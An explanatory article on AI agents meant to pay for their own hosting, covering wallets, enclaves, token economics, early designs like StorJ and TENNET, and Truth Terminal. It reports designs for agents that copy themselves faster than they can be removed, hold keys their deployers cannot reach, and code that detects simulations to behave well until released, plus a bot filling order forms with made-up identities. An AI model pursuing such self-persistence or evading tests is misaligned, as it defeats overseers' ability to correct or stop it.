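# Self-funding AI agents: experiments with software meant to pay for its own hosting

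## What a self-funding agent is and what it has to pay for

A self-funding agent is an AI program meant to cover its running costs with money that it earns or raises and controls itself. Its main costs are computer rental and language model fees, and the money is usually cryptocurrency. Several projects have released such agents since late 2024. Some can also start successors, as on the platform Spore.fun, where each new agent begins by issuing a crypto token to raise funds. Before today's language models existed, programmers had already designed, and in a few cases run, simpler software that was supposed to pay for its own servers.

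Writers use several names for overlapping kinds of agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a persistent AI system that acquires and spends the resources for its own operation and needs no ongoing human participation. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) instead emphasizes that the infrastructure an agent runs on prevents any single party from overriding it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payment security, uses a looser term, "autonomous financial agent", for an agent that keeps money or payment credentials and makes transactions without a person approving each one. A company's purchasing assistant with a spending limit could meet that last definition without earning any money.

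### The working parts

A language model takes in text and returns text, and between calls it does nothing. To make an agent, a programmer writes an ordinary program that calls the model in a loop. On each pass, the program builds a prompt from its standing instructions, its notes on earlier passes and anything new, such as incoming messages or the current balance. It sends the prompt to the model and looks in the reply for an action it can carry out, such as posting a message, running code or making a payment. It then carries out the action, records the result and starts again.

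The program that runs the loop is small, so a cheap rented server is often enough. The model usually runs on the hardware of a separate provider, which charges by the amount of text processed (the inference cost). The agent therefore has at least two suppliers to pay from the start, and every pass through the loop costs money, even one that leads to no action.

The agent's money sits in a blockchain wallet. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and it records how much belongs to each address. To pay someone, the holder of an address signs a message with the address's private key, a long secret number. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard account on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has had a single private key since 2015. Whoever has the key can spend the funds, and a program can sign as easily as a person can.

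To spend the money in its wallet on computing time, the agent needs suppliers that accept crypto. Qu and colleagues name two, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, which pass requests on to language models, and report that cloud hosts that take crypto are beginning to appear. An open standard for payments, x402, is named after "402 Payment Required", a response code that the designers of the web set aside for payments but hardly anyone used. Under x402, a server answers a request with a price, and the program sends the request again with a signed payment attached. The payment is normally in a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

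### Why the money is in crypto

Banks need to identify their customers, and a program has no passport or company registration. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, notes that US rules require banks to have procedures for forming a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity. On a blockchain, generating a pair of keys is enough to send and receive money, which *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) gives as one of three reasons for building agents there. Xu also points to the small size of the payments. Card processors charge a minimum of about 30 cents plus a percentage, so the fee on a model call priced at a tenth of a cent would be about 300 times the price.

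Some of the people who make this case have a stake in it. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, wrote in March 2026 that agents cannot open bank accounts but can have crypto wallets; Coinbase had launched a line of wallets for agents the month before (FinTech Weekly, 2026). Xu's paper proposes a blockchain-based economy.

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a long academic survey, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) are less enthusiastic. They point out that programs can and do make payments through centralised financial systems, so automatic payment does not require a blockchain. That seems right, but an ordinary account still has to be in the name of a person or company. This is no obstacle for a shopping assistant, but it is one for an agent that is supposed to keep running after its maker has lost interest.

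Crypto doesn't remove every gatekeeper either. Qu and colleagues observe that, under the blockchain's own rules, nobody can disable a wallet. But the issuer of a stablecoin can freeze the coins inside it, and Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether, which issue the stablecoins USDC and USDT, do so when sanctions authorities ask. An agent can avoid this by holding a currency with no issuer, such as ether, but then its savings rise and fall with the market while many of its bills are fixed in dollars.

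### What an enclave adds

Anyone who has a copy of a wallet's key can control the wallet. On an ordinary server, that includes the person who deployed the agent and potentially the company that owns the hardware, since both may be able to read the machine's memory or disk. A deployer who promises to leave the agent's money alone can't prove that they will.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. If a program generates its private key inside the enclave and never sends it out, whoever deployed the program never sees the key. In 2024, researchers from the AI group Nous Research and the crypto group Teleport/Flashbots released tee_hee_he, an agent that held the keys to its own Ethereum address this way.

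The hardware gives outsiders evidence of this arrangement through an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running in the enclave. In Nous Research's version, the statement contains a hash of the whole machine image (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the image) and a field that the program fills in itself, for example with its public key. It also shows whether the firmware is up to date and includes a chain of signatures leading back to the chip maker. A sceptic can build the image from the published source code and compare its hash with the one in the attestation. If the hashes match and the field contains the wallet's public key, the key was generated by the published program and not by an altered version with a back door for the deployer.

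This evidence is useful for identifying the code, but it does not show that the code is honest or good at earning money. It also covers only what runs inside the enclave. If the program sends its prompts to an outside model service, everyone has to trust that service to run the model faithfully, as Nous Research acknowledges of its own agent. The operator cannot read the key but can still stop the machine, and a key that exists only in one enclave is lost with that enclave unless the design includes a way to restore it elsewhere.

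The hardware has weaknesses too. According to Allen and colleagues, makers of current server enclaves designed them to resist hostile software and gave up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed. Researchers exploited this in an attack called TEE.Fail by placing a device on the connection between processor and memory. The claim that the deployer cannot read the keys is therefore fairly safe when the deployer rents a machine in a guarded data centre, but much weaker when the deployer keeps the machine at home.

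### Tokens and what they are worth

Most of the existing agents that Qu and colleagues reviewed get their money from a single source, typically issuing a memecoin rather than selling useful work. A memecoin is a token that gives its holder no claim on any income and whose price depends on attention and speculation. A token is a unit that a program on a blockchain keeps count of. Anyone can create one, and launch sites are websites where a user or a program can do so and open a market in the token within minutes.

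That market is often a liquidity pool, a shared reserve of two tokens that traders buy from and sell to automatically. A common pricing rule keeps the product of the two reserves constant. In an invented example that ignores fees, an agent's token has a total supply of one billion, and its pool holds one million of those tokens and $10,000 in stablecoins, so the price is one cent. Multiplying the latest price by the total supply gives the fully diluted valuation, here $10 million. This kind of figure tends to appear in headlines.

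Suppose the agent holds a million tokens, worth $10,000 at the latest price, and sells them to pay for servers. The pool then holds two million tokens, so it must hold $5,000 to keep the product constant. The agent receives the other $5,000, half of what its tokens were worth at the latest price, and the price falls by three quarters. If every holder outside the pool sold at once, together they would get $9,990 for 99.9 per cent of the supply of a token nominally worth $10 million. Real pools differ in their rules and new buyers may arrive, but a fully diluted valuation is never money that the agent has. The same caution applies to totals for the whole field, such as the estimate, cited by Xia and colleagues, that blockchain-based AI agents had a combined market valuation of $8.6 billion in December 2024.

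### Break-even and runway

Qu and colleagues write the condition for self-funding as an inequality over some chosen period, such as a day or a week:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue. The costs are inference (C_inf), external tools and paid interfaces (C_tool), server and storage rental (C_cloud), blockchain transaction fees (C_tx), and money wasted on failures and retries (C_retry). The definitions overlap a little because the paper counts model calls under inference and language-model interfaces under tools, so someone filling in the formula could count the same expense twice.

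Inference deserves the most attention because its cost grows with activity. A server costs the same whether the agent is busy or idle, but each attempt to earn money requires more calls to the model. Qu and colleagues cite a reported operating cost of about one dollar an hour for agents on an inexpensive model, MiniMax M2.5. An agent running continuously at that rate would need about $168 a week before it paid for anything else. Failed attempts also raise the cost of each finished job. If an attempt costs 50 cents and four in five succeed, each finished job costs about 63 cents on average, but if only one in five succeeds, it costs $2.50.

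An agent can look self-funding on this test when it is not, because the result depends on the period chosen. A single token sale may cover that week's costs many times over but bring in nothing the following year. The formula also leaves out the unpaid work of the developer who repairs the program and the initial deposit that someone put into the wallet.

Break-even also leaves out the balance. An agent can run at a loss for a long time if it starts rich, and an agent that breaks even on average can still fail if a large bill arrives before the income does. The usual measure here is the runway, which is how long a balance lasts at the present rate of loss:

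runway = balance ÷ (cost − income)

An agent with $300 in stablecoins, costs of $12 a day and income of $7 a day loses $5 a day, which gives it a runway of 60 days. If its income drops to $2 a day, the runway shrinks to 30 days. If the agent held the $300 in its own memecoin instead and the token's price halved overnight, the runway would also shrink to 30 days, even with income and costs unchanged. Once income matches or exceeds costs, the formula no longer gives an end date, and the agent at least breaks even for as long as those rates hold.

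### Four levels and four questions

Qu and colleagues place break-even on a ladder of increasing independence:

- **Level 1, tool-assisted.** A human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the means of payment, and can end the agent by stopping the process or withdrawing its credentials.
- **Level 2, economically self-sustained.** The agent holds and spends its own funds and breaks even, but it still depends on a particular host or account. Whoever shuts that down stops the agent, however much money it has.
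- **Level 3, replication-persistent.** The agent can rent new machines, transfer its keys and memory to them and resume there, so that it continues as a lineage of copies, provided new copies appear faster than others can remove them.
- **Level 4, fully self-sovereign.** The agent can also revise its own strategies and code, test the changes and put them into use as conditions change.

As of April 2026, the paper counted no system at the top of this ladder and found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods. The ladder is a reasonable description of where the technology might go, but it fits the actual experiments less well, because each level assumes the one below it and real projects skip levels. For example, a developer can let an agent copy itself before it has earned anything and pay for the copies with investors' money. An agent can hold money, earn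 money, pay its own bills and have no owner in almost any combination.

*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) defines decentralised agents by their ownership of wallet keys and their control of digital assets. To establish who can spend a particular agent's money, it helps to find out where its key was generated, who else has a copy and whether a person must approve payments. An agent can meet the definition and hold a large sum without having earned any of it.

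The break-even formula counts all money that enters the agent's wallet as revenue, regardless of who paid it or why. A customer who buys a piece of work may buy another. Donors, investors and memecoin buyers are instead funding the agent or betting on it, and their money may stop when attention fades.

An agent can hold a lot of money and still be subsidised, because its developer may be paying for the server and the model with a credit card while the agent's wallet grows. Evidence that the agent pays its own suppliers would be regular payments from its wallet to the host or the model provider, without a person converting the money in between.

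**Is there an owner?** The answer depends partly on who can stop the agent or change its code, and partly on the law. Allen and colleagues distinguish autonomy as acting on one's own perception and learning from autonomy as resisting tampering or shutdown. They argue that a wallet provides neither. It lets a program make payments without asking permission, which they call automation, but the operator can still turn off the server. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists legal responsibility among the problems that a blockchain does not solve, and Qu and colleagues find that legal systems do not currently recognise AI software as an actor in its own right. Xu adds that placing an agent inside a shell company or a trust does not get round this, because such entities still depend on human directors or beneficiaries.

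## Earlier self-funding programs: StorJ, the Delft servers and on-chain artworks

In 2011, a forum user called julz described a program that could earn bitcoins and use them to pay its running costs. *Agent*, a page of design notes on the Bitcoin Wiki, traces the idea to that post and to Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer who extended it in the same discussion. These early programs followed fixed rules and had no language model, so they paid nothing for inference and their main expense was server rental.

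### StorJ, a file host that pays its own rent

Maxwell (2011), in *StorJ*, described a simple file-sharing site. A user sends enough bitcoin to cover 24 hours of storage and one download, then uploads the file. Each further day and each byte transferred reduces the file's balance. Once the balance falls below zero, the site blocks downloads, and if it stays negative for long enough, the site deletes the file. Anyone can pay to keep a file online. Maxwell chose this business because he thought a well-built site would need no maintenance and would always have customers.

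The site pays for its server out of this revenue. When it has money to spare, it rents a second server from another company and starts a copy of itself there. Each copy sets its prices according to its own costs, so a copy on a cheap host can undercut the others and save up for further copies sooner. The program can also buy advertising, domain names and graphic design. It can't judge the quality of a design itself, but it can show a new design to some visitors, compare their behaviour with everyone else's and keep whichever version does better.

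Maxwell did not think a program could find new hosting companies for itself, because that would require better AI than existed. He proposed that it buy the knowledge from people:

1. The program announces that it wants to expand and asks for a script that explains how to install itself at a new host and survive there. Each bidder also puts up the full cost of starting the new copy, and something extra.
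2. The program (now the parent) pays the new host the minimum, starts the copy (the child) and runs a series of tests on it.
3. If the child passes, the parent begins to send it customers. At first the parent relays their traffic so that it can check how the child treats them, and later it sends them there directly. In return, the child pays the parent a share of its profits.
4. If the child stops paying or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the money.
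5. If the child runs well for long enough, the parent repays the bidder with interest, keeps some of the money for itself and gives up its access to the child.

The program cannot distinguish a good script from a bad one, so it relies on the deposit. A bidder who submits a useless script loses money, and an honest bidder earns interest. An honest bidder could start a file-hosting site alone, but that site would not have the customers that the parent sends.

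The arrangement is weaker against a child that behaves well during probation and badly afterwards. Maxwell allowed parents to accept altered versions of the program as well as new installation scripts, and suggested that they run the altered code in a simulation first. He conceded that it is very hard to stop such code from detecting the simulation and behaving well until release. But he argued that a parent has little to lose from one bad child, and that it can wait longer before trusting an altered child with customers than it would with an exact copy. Useful changes would then build up over the generations, even though no single copy could improve itself.

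A copy may also lose the ability to deal with its host, for example because the host changes its ordering system. Maxwell proposed that the copy move its wallet and data to another host before the lease ends. Because a dishonest host could steal the wallet, it would move only to hosts where earlier copies had survived for a long time. He suggested that it might also split itself between several hosts to limit the loss.

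All of this was a design, and Maxwell gave no estimate of what the site would earn or what a server would cost.

### A child that proves it holds its own key

Other readers worried more than Maxwell had about hosts stealing from the program. Amiller (2012), in *Talk:Agent*, objected that whoever runs a rented server can read the program's private key and take its money. Cryptographers had proved in 2001 that there is no general method for scrambling a program so that it can still sign payments but nobody can extract its key. Amiller concluded that an agent could safely rent storage or bandwidth from strangers, but not computers on which to run copies of itself. He thought StorJ avoided the problem because it only rented storage. This is hard to reconcile with Maxwell's essay, in which every new copy runs on a rented server.

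The design on Bitcoin Wiki gets around the problem with hardware, as tee_hee_he and other agents later did with enclaves. The parent copies the child's code to the rented server without giving it any money. The code enters a protected mode of the processor, generates a private key there and encrypts it so that only the same code on the same machine can recover it. The hardware then produces an attestation that this code was in control when it generated the key for a particular address. The parent sends the child its starting funds only after checking the attestation. Without this check, a dishonest host could supply its own address and take the money.

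The protected code also records what customers have paid and what the child owes the host. When the host sends a bill, the code checks it against this record and signs a payment only if the two agree. The host's ordinary operating system passes the signed payment to the Bitcoin network but never handles the key.

The hardware of the time could barely do this. Flicker, the research project that the wiki page cites as a demonstration, could protect only short computations. The page claims only that tampering with the security chip would be too much trouble for a thief unless the sums were very large.

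### TENNET, a server that buys the next server

In the spring of 2016, three computer science students at Delft University of Technology tried to build a self-funding program called TENNET, short for Tribler Exit Node Network (Bakker, v.d. Berg and Boodt, *Autonomous Self-replicating Code*, 2016). They ruled out any guarantee of security from the start, so the program's wallet was on an ordinary rented server.

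Tribler is a file-sharing program from the same university that hides its users by routing their traffic through other computers. The last computer in the chain, which connects to the wider BitTorrent network, is called an exit node. Outsiders see the exit node's address instead of the downloader's, so complaints about pirated films go to the company that hosts it. A single company hosted all of Tribler's exit nodes and could have shut them all down at once. The Tribler team asked the students for exit nodes that would spread across many hosting companies and pay for their own hosting.

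The program was meant to earn its income by selling upload credit. Tribler had begun to keep a shared record, called Multichain, of how much each participant had uploaded and downloaded. Participants with a good record might one day get faster downloads, and others might then pay for some of their credit. An exit node uploads a great deal, so it would build up credit, sell it for Bitcoin on a marketplace that another student group was writing, and use the Bitcoin to rent a new server before the lease on its old one ran out. It would then install itself on the new server and start again. If it had money left over, it would rent more servers for copies of itself.

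To explain how an agent should divide its money, the students used an imaginary unit, the server credit, which pays for one server for one cycle. Agent A starts with five. It keeps two, one to rent its next server and one to hold in its wallet for the cycle after that, and spends the other three on servers for three children. The students also wrote that a parent should save more than one credit per child, but in this example the children start with empty wallets. At the end of the cycle, one child has earned enough to continue and to start a child of its own. Another cannot afford its next server, so it sends what it has to A.

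This last rule makes sense because an agent with less than the price of a server will lose its machine before it can earn the rest. If a child has 0.6 credits and its parent has 1.4, they can afford only one server separately, but two if the child hands over its credits. A parent always pays for its own survival first, so the money goes to the agent most likely to last. The rule seems to have had low priority, since the students listed passing on the contents of an expiring wallet among the features to add only if time allowed.

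Buying the server was the hardest part to automate. Maxwell had written that the hosts accepting Bitcoin all offered electronic interfaces for ordering, but five years later the students could not find one that both took Bitcoin and had an interface for programs. TENNET therefore operated a web browser as a person would. It opened the host's order page, chose the cheapest plan, filled in the form with made-up personal details, read the amount and address from the payment page and sent the bitcoins. It then logged in to the host's control panel, reinstalled the new server with a password it chose, connected to it and downloaded its own code from the code-sharing site GitHub.

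The program ran into different problems at each host. One banned it for fraud because it had picked a country at random on the form, and the country did not match its IP address. The students then added a step that looks up the server's location. Another host sent passwords by email, so the program had to open a disposable mailbox and read the message.

The students also gave each agent a preference among five hosts, which it passed on to its children with a small change. All five hosts start with a weight of 0.5. When an agent buys from one of them, the new agent's weight for that host rises to about 0.6 and the others fall slightly, so the host's chance of being chosen next time goes from 20 to about 24 per cent. If a host shuts agents down, they have few descendants to inherit a preference for it. The students expected the population to drift towards cheap, tolerant hosts without anyone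 having to identify them in advance.

### What happened in the 2016 trials

Bakker and colleagues planned three prototypes. In the first, a computer with money in its wallet bought a server and installed the program there. The students checked that the new server had a working wallet and passed the automated tests. This prototype tested buying a server and copying the program to it, but not earning the money, which the project supplied.

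The tests left the students with several rented servers, which they used to run exit nodes and compare the hosts. The results depended on how strictly each company enforced its rules, although the students had expected the host with the lowest advertised price per gigabyte to do best. A server at Zappiehost uploaded about 150 gigabytes a day, which they estimated was a sixtieth of the entire exit node network's traffic. It used six times its bandwidth allowance, and the company let it keep running. THCServers shut down a server for copyright infringement in less than a day, after roughly 150 gigabytes in total. For a program that pays by the month, such an early shutdown makes the cost per gigabyte much higher than the advertised price.

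The second prototype was supposed to copy itself from server to server while running an exit node and adjusting its preferences. The marketplace did not exist yet, so instead of relying on earnings, each child would receive all of its parent's money. The trial never took place because the money to start it arrived late and one of the hosts had meanwhile changed its website, which broke the code that placed orders there. The Tribler team did not want to commit more money until the students had repaired the code, and by then the students had run out of time.

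The third prototype would have sold credit and started as many child servers as it could afford. When the students handed in their thesis, they had written most of the code, but the other group's marketplace was not working. They had tested the functions individually, but no TENNET server had earned enough to pay for its successor.

Even a working marketplace would not have shown that the agent could support itself. The students acknowledged that Multichain credit had no proven value and that sales would depend on an automatic buyer, which spent Bitcoin on credit to create artificial demand. The agent's revenue would then be a subsidy from whoever funded the buyer. The students wrote that unless people came to want the credit for themselves, the system "in its current form will never work".

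### From PlebNet to Mycelium

A second group of Delft students continued the work in *PlebNet* (Heijligers, van den Berg and Hoppenbrouwer, 2017), splitting the software into two programs. Cloudomate bought servers with Bitcoin from several hosts, and a program also called PlebNet used Cloudomate to run exit nodes, sell the resulting reputation and expand. The students called the result a "botnet for good". A botnet is a network of computers under automated control, usually for criminal purposes.

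PlebNet later became Dollynator, named after the cloned sheep Dolly and the film *The Terminator*. According to Tribler's *Dollynator* documentation, every five minutes the program checks that its exit node is running, picks a server to buy next and calculates the price. It still sells bandwidth credit for Bitcoin, and by default it waits until the last day of its lease to put all its credit up for sale. It also rents a virtual private network, which hides the server's address, as protection against copyright complaints.

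Dollynator replaced the inherited preferences with a more elaborate form of learning, in which each server keeps a table of scores for the available offers. A successful purchase raises an offer's score and a failed one lowers it. The server also rates its current host by the credit it has earned there relative to the money spent. Servers exchange tables, so a new server can benefit from others' purchases, but a server's own experience always counts for at least 20 per cent of an update. Child servers start with their parent's table.

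These changes help a program spend its money well but do little about the shortage of customers. Tribler still supplied a "buybot" that bought credit with Bitcoin when the market had too few buyers.

In TorrentFreak's *Researchers Use a Blockchain to Boost Anonymous Torrent Sharing* (January 2018), Johan Pouwelse, the Delft professor who leads Tribler, described an "army of bots" that was already selling bandwidth tokens for Bitcoin to pay its monthly hosting bills. The article doesn't give the number of bots or their earnings. The following year, his laboratory made the project's largest reported purchase of capacity, 14.4 petabytes of bandwidth that the bots were to help manage. According to TorrentFreak, the laboratory paid for it by selling a three-digit number of bitcoins that the university had mined years earlier, rather than with the bots' earnings.

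Mycelium, the latest version in this line, no longer sells credit. TorrentFreak's *Researchers Create Self-Replicating Seedbox in Quest for Decentralized Democracy* described it in July 2026. It is a seedbox, a server that keeps files available to other BitTorrent users. It shares only material under Creative Commons licences, which permit copying, so it should avoid the complaints that ended the THCServers trial. Supporters donate bitcoin, and when there is enough, the system rents another server and starts another seedbox. It depends on GitHub for its code and on one company, SporeStack, for its servers. SporeStack accepts bitcoin and takes orders from programs, so Mycelium no longer has to imitate a person filling in a form.

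How far Mycelium runs without a person is less clear. The project's code repository, Tribler's *superorganism-experiment*, lists among its features a server that can buy another server and clone itself. But as of April 2026, its setup instructions have an operator create the wallet, pay SporeStack, rent the server and install the program, with a separate command for each step. The installation command gives the new server an extended public key. A program can use such a key to create donation addresses and watch the balance, but not to spend anything, so the operator still controls the money under these instructions.

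The repository also contains a simulation of the economics. In each round, every server owes rent, those that cannot pay shut down, and a "faucet" adds new money. Each survivor then does nothing, starts a child with part of its funds, or donates all its funds and shuts down. This last option resembles TENNET's rule for failing agents. Because the faucet stands in for the donors, the simulation can show how a population might divide its income, but not whether anyone would provide it.

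### Plantoid, a sculpture that collects for its successor

Other projects avoided renting a server by putting the program on a blockchain. Such a program, called a smart contract, is stored and run jointly by the computers that maintain the blockchain. It can hold money at its own address and pay it out under rules in its code, without a private key that a host could steal.

Plantoid, an early example from art, is a series of metal sculptures shaped like flowering plants, made by the legal scholar and artist Primavera De Filippi and her collective Okhaos. Visitors "feed" a sculpture by sending bitcoin to its wallet, and it moves and opens its petals in response. Myers (2015), in *Plantoid*, quotes the project's suggestion that a first Plantoid might need $1,000 to blossom fully. It is then ready to reproduce, and the money pays artists and welders to build another. Ethereum contracts set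 out how this should happen, and supporters can submit and discuss proposals for the next sculpture.

Plantoid's income comes from donations. In return, donors see the sculpture move and light up, and they may help decide where it goes and what its offspring looks like. The program needs no server of its own, but its main expense is human labour, which costs far more than a month's hosting.

When the project began, it collected donations in Bitcoin, but its rules were in an Ethereum contract. Myers noted that Ethereum contracts could not yet manage Bitcoin balances, so the contract could record that a Plantoid had reached its target but could not pay the welder with the donated coins. Myers expected the project to switch to ether or adopt one of the systems then being developed to link the two blockchains.

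The claim that nobody owns a Plantoid also fits poorly with some gallery listings. STWST's festival programme entry, *plantoid*, says that people neither buy nor sell the sculptures and cannot own them as objects. But Kate Vass Galerie's *Primavera De Filippi* page marks Plantoid #5 "sold out", and another gallery has a page for Plantoid 14 in its online shop.

By 2024 the project was also offering AI-generated video for sale. In *'Bespoke Seedling of an Imagined Future' from Plantoid 15*, Sotheby's listed a video that generative AI would make from the buyer's answer to a question about the future. The buyer would receive it as a non-fungible token (NFT), a blockchain token that stands for one particular item. Sotheby's estimated the price at $7,000 to $10,000, several times the $1,000 in the original example. The number 15 suggests a long series of sculptures, but it does not establish that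 each one paid for the next.

### A contract that sells pictures and pays people to run it

*Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes agents that reproduce without a sculptor. Each is a contract that creates pictures, sells them as NFTs and uses the proceeds to copy itself. The researchers, who work at the company Alternative Machine, wrote the paper in 2022.

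Every agent has a short "genome" from which the contract draws a branching, tree-like figure. The method comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins's program Biomorph, which generates complicated shapes from a few numbers. Storing data on a blockchain is expensive, and with this method the contract can store only the numbers and compute the picture from them. A child's genome differs slightly from its parent's, which changes the child's appearance and behaviour. Agents whose pictures sell for more can afford more children, so buyers' taste influences how the population evolves.

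Copying is cheap because each child is a very small contract that stores its own genome and money and uses the functions of a shared contract. Selling took more work because the large NFT marketplaces did not let a contract list its own goods. The researchers therefore gave each agent a function through which anyone can buy a picture at or above its asking price. They also built a website to make buying easier, although buyers can deal with the contract directly.

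Ethereum charges a fee in ether for every computation, and a contract cannot start one by itself, so someone with an ordinary account has to call it and pay the fee. Masumori and colleagues have the agent repay the caller with a little extra. If copying an agent cost, say, 0.010 ether in fees and the contract paid the caller 0.011, the caller would make 0.001 ether. The people who bought the pictures fund both the copying and the caller's profit. The caller chooses only when to call the contract, and its code determines what happens next, making a copy only if the agent has enough ether.

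Contracts on Ethereum, including Plantoid's, can act only when someone outside sends a transaction. If an agent pays people to send these transactions, someone is more likely to do so after its makers have left. But if transaction fees rise above the payment, nobody has a financial reason to send one.

An agent of this kind costs nothing to run while idle. TENNET had to pay for a server every month or lose it, but a contract with no ether stays on the blockchain until somebody buys a picture, so it can last as long as Ethereum does. However, it can do very little, because each step costs a fee and running a language model inside a contract would be far too expensive.

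The researchers put their system on Rinkeby, a test version of Ethereum, where it grew to 225 agents. Ether on a test network is free and has no market value, so the trial showed that the copying and selling functions worked, but not that anyone would pay for the pictures. The researchers announced a launch on the main Ethereum network, where buyers would spend real money.

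## Truth Terminal and agents funded by a token

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that began posting on the social network X in June 2024. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, started it as an art project. Unlike the Delft servers and the picture-selling contracts, which had something to sell but no proven customers, it received money without selling anything. An investor gave it bitcoin, and strangers then sent it memecoins with a nominal value of tens of millions of dollars.

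### Andreessen's bitcoin

Truth Terminal grew out of Infinite Backrooms, a website where Ayrey had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus model talk to each other endlessly. According to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*, one conversation turned into mock-religious talk about "goatse", an obscene image from the early internet. Ayrey wrote a paper about it and later gave the paper to Truth Terminal, a version of Meta's Llama model that he had trained further. The bot posted about goatse for months afterwards. In Agnew's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey estimated that the extra training used only about 500 megabytes of material.

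In July 2024 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, asked the bot in a public chat whether it would accept a grant, the Daily Dot reported. The bot replied with a list that included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning its model, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000, to an address the bot had posted. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the payment to 9 July.

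Ayrey had created the wallet. The Daily Dot could not tell whether the software had any access to it, and noted that whoever controlled the wallet soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets. Andreessen later described the payment as an unconditional research grant to both Truth Terminal and Ayrey, while Protos argued that he had simply funded a person. Protos seems to be right as far as control of the money goes. The bot's replies may have helped persuade Andreessen, but nothing suggests that Ayrey needed the bot's agreement to spend the bitcoin.

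### Who created GOAT, and what it was worth

On 10 October 2024 somebody created a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a launch site for tokens on the Solana blockchain. The creator tagged Truth Terminal on X, and the bot endorsed the token. The following Tuesday, an X account known for alarming posts about AI wrote that the bot had received Andreessen's bitcoin and had "spawned" a token worth $150 million. Many readers took this to mean the bot had launched GOAT itself, and the token doubled in value by the end of the day.

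Ayrey said that neither he nor the bot had made the GOAT token. The published accounts support him, although some are muddled. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, wrote that the grant had sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token, but credited GOAT to an anonymous developer. Fortune (2024) also credited the token to an anonymous developer, but then named the developer as Pump.fun, which is the site where it was launched. The Information wrote only that "someone" had minted the token.

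Ayrey's denial rests on his own word, but the public record of who held GOAT is consistent with it. Blockworks found that he and the bot together held about 0.3 per cent of the supply, all of it gifts. A creator hoping to get rich would probably have kept more, though a creator could also have held tokens in anonymous wallets.

Accounts of the token's peak differ mainly because reporters looked at different times. DL News reported a high of $300 million about a week after the launch, The Information a value of over $500 million after ten days, and Fortune $722 million on 24 October. The token peaked later, reaching $1.36 on 17 November 2024 according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus* page. Almost all of the one billion tokens were in circulation, so that price implies a market value of about $1.36 billion. CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus* page lists a high of $1.35, and another article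 in Fortune (2024) puts the November peak at $1.3 billion.

By 19 December the value had dropped to $510 million. In August 2026 it was about $14 million, 99 per cent below the high.

### Who approved the posts and held the keys

When GOAT took off, Ayrey announced that Truth Terminal had written all its tweets itself, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. But he controlled the account. He told DL News that he monitored the posts in case he had to "stop it from saying something racist", and that he had deleted only two, both showing the original goatse picture. Blockworks described tighter control, with Ayrey approving the posts before they went out.

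Ayrey's interview with Agnew shows how both descriptions can be accurate. The model produces several possible continuations, and Ayrey chooses among them and has the model continue from there. The model writes the posts, but Ayrey partly decides what is published. This makes it hard to say how far the bot promoted GOAT on its own. The Information reported that the bot promoted the token without prompting from Ayrey, which is possible even if he let the posts through.

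The money was under firmer human control than the posts. Unlike tee_hee_he, Truth Terminal had no key hidden from its maker. In the same announcement, Ayrey said that he managed the bot's wallet and would transfer it to a trust or similar body. He said he would not change the wallet's holdings until that body had a transparent way of making decisions. He had 1.25 million GOAT of his own, which were also gifts, and said that he had not traded since the hype began because he knew too much about how the bot worked.

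Depending on one person also carried risks. On 29 October 2024, attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and advertised a fake "Infinite Backrooms" token. Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal* page reports that they made about $600,000 before the token's price collapsed. The attackers did not reach the bot's account or wallets, but the team moved the funds to new wallets as a precaution.

It is less clear who paid for computing. Andreessen's grant was partly for hardware and fine-tuning. In January 2025 Ayrey said there was now enough money to hire a team, give grants and buy graphics processors, the chips that run language models, but these were plans for people to spend money on the bot's behalf. Protos reported that Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down at any time. The reports describe no regular payments from the bot's wallet to a host or a model provider.

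### A foundation to hold the assets

Ayrey announced in January 2025 that a foundation now held Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025), the foundation was meant to protect the project from outside interference and provide legal and technical help. A finance committee discussed with Ayrey how to manage the tokens. According to Coinlive, he compared the arrangement to a temporary guardianship and said the ultimate aim was to make the bot an independent entity.

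Tax was another reason for it. Vasileva reported in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an outsized tax bill. If the tokens counted as his own income at their market price when they arrived, he could owe tax on millions of dollars and have no realistic way of raising the money.

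Solana Compass calls the body the Truth Collective and describes it as a non-profit set up in early 2025 to hold the wallets. But in November 2026 the same page noted that the roadmap on Truth Terminal's official wiki still listed the "legal container" as in progress, with legal personhood as a distant goal. Ayrey may have set up an interim body and left the permanent one for later, or the roadmap may be out of date. Either way, people still control the assets almost two years after the announcement. The bot still posts on X, and Ayrey decides which of its replies to publish.

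### Gifts

Truth Terminal received money in one of three ways a token can fund an agent. The other two are selling tokens the agent holds and taking a share of trading fees.

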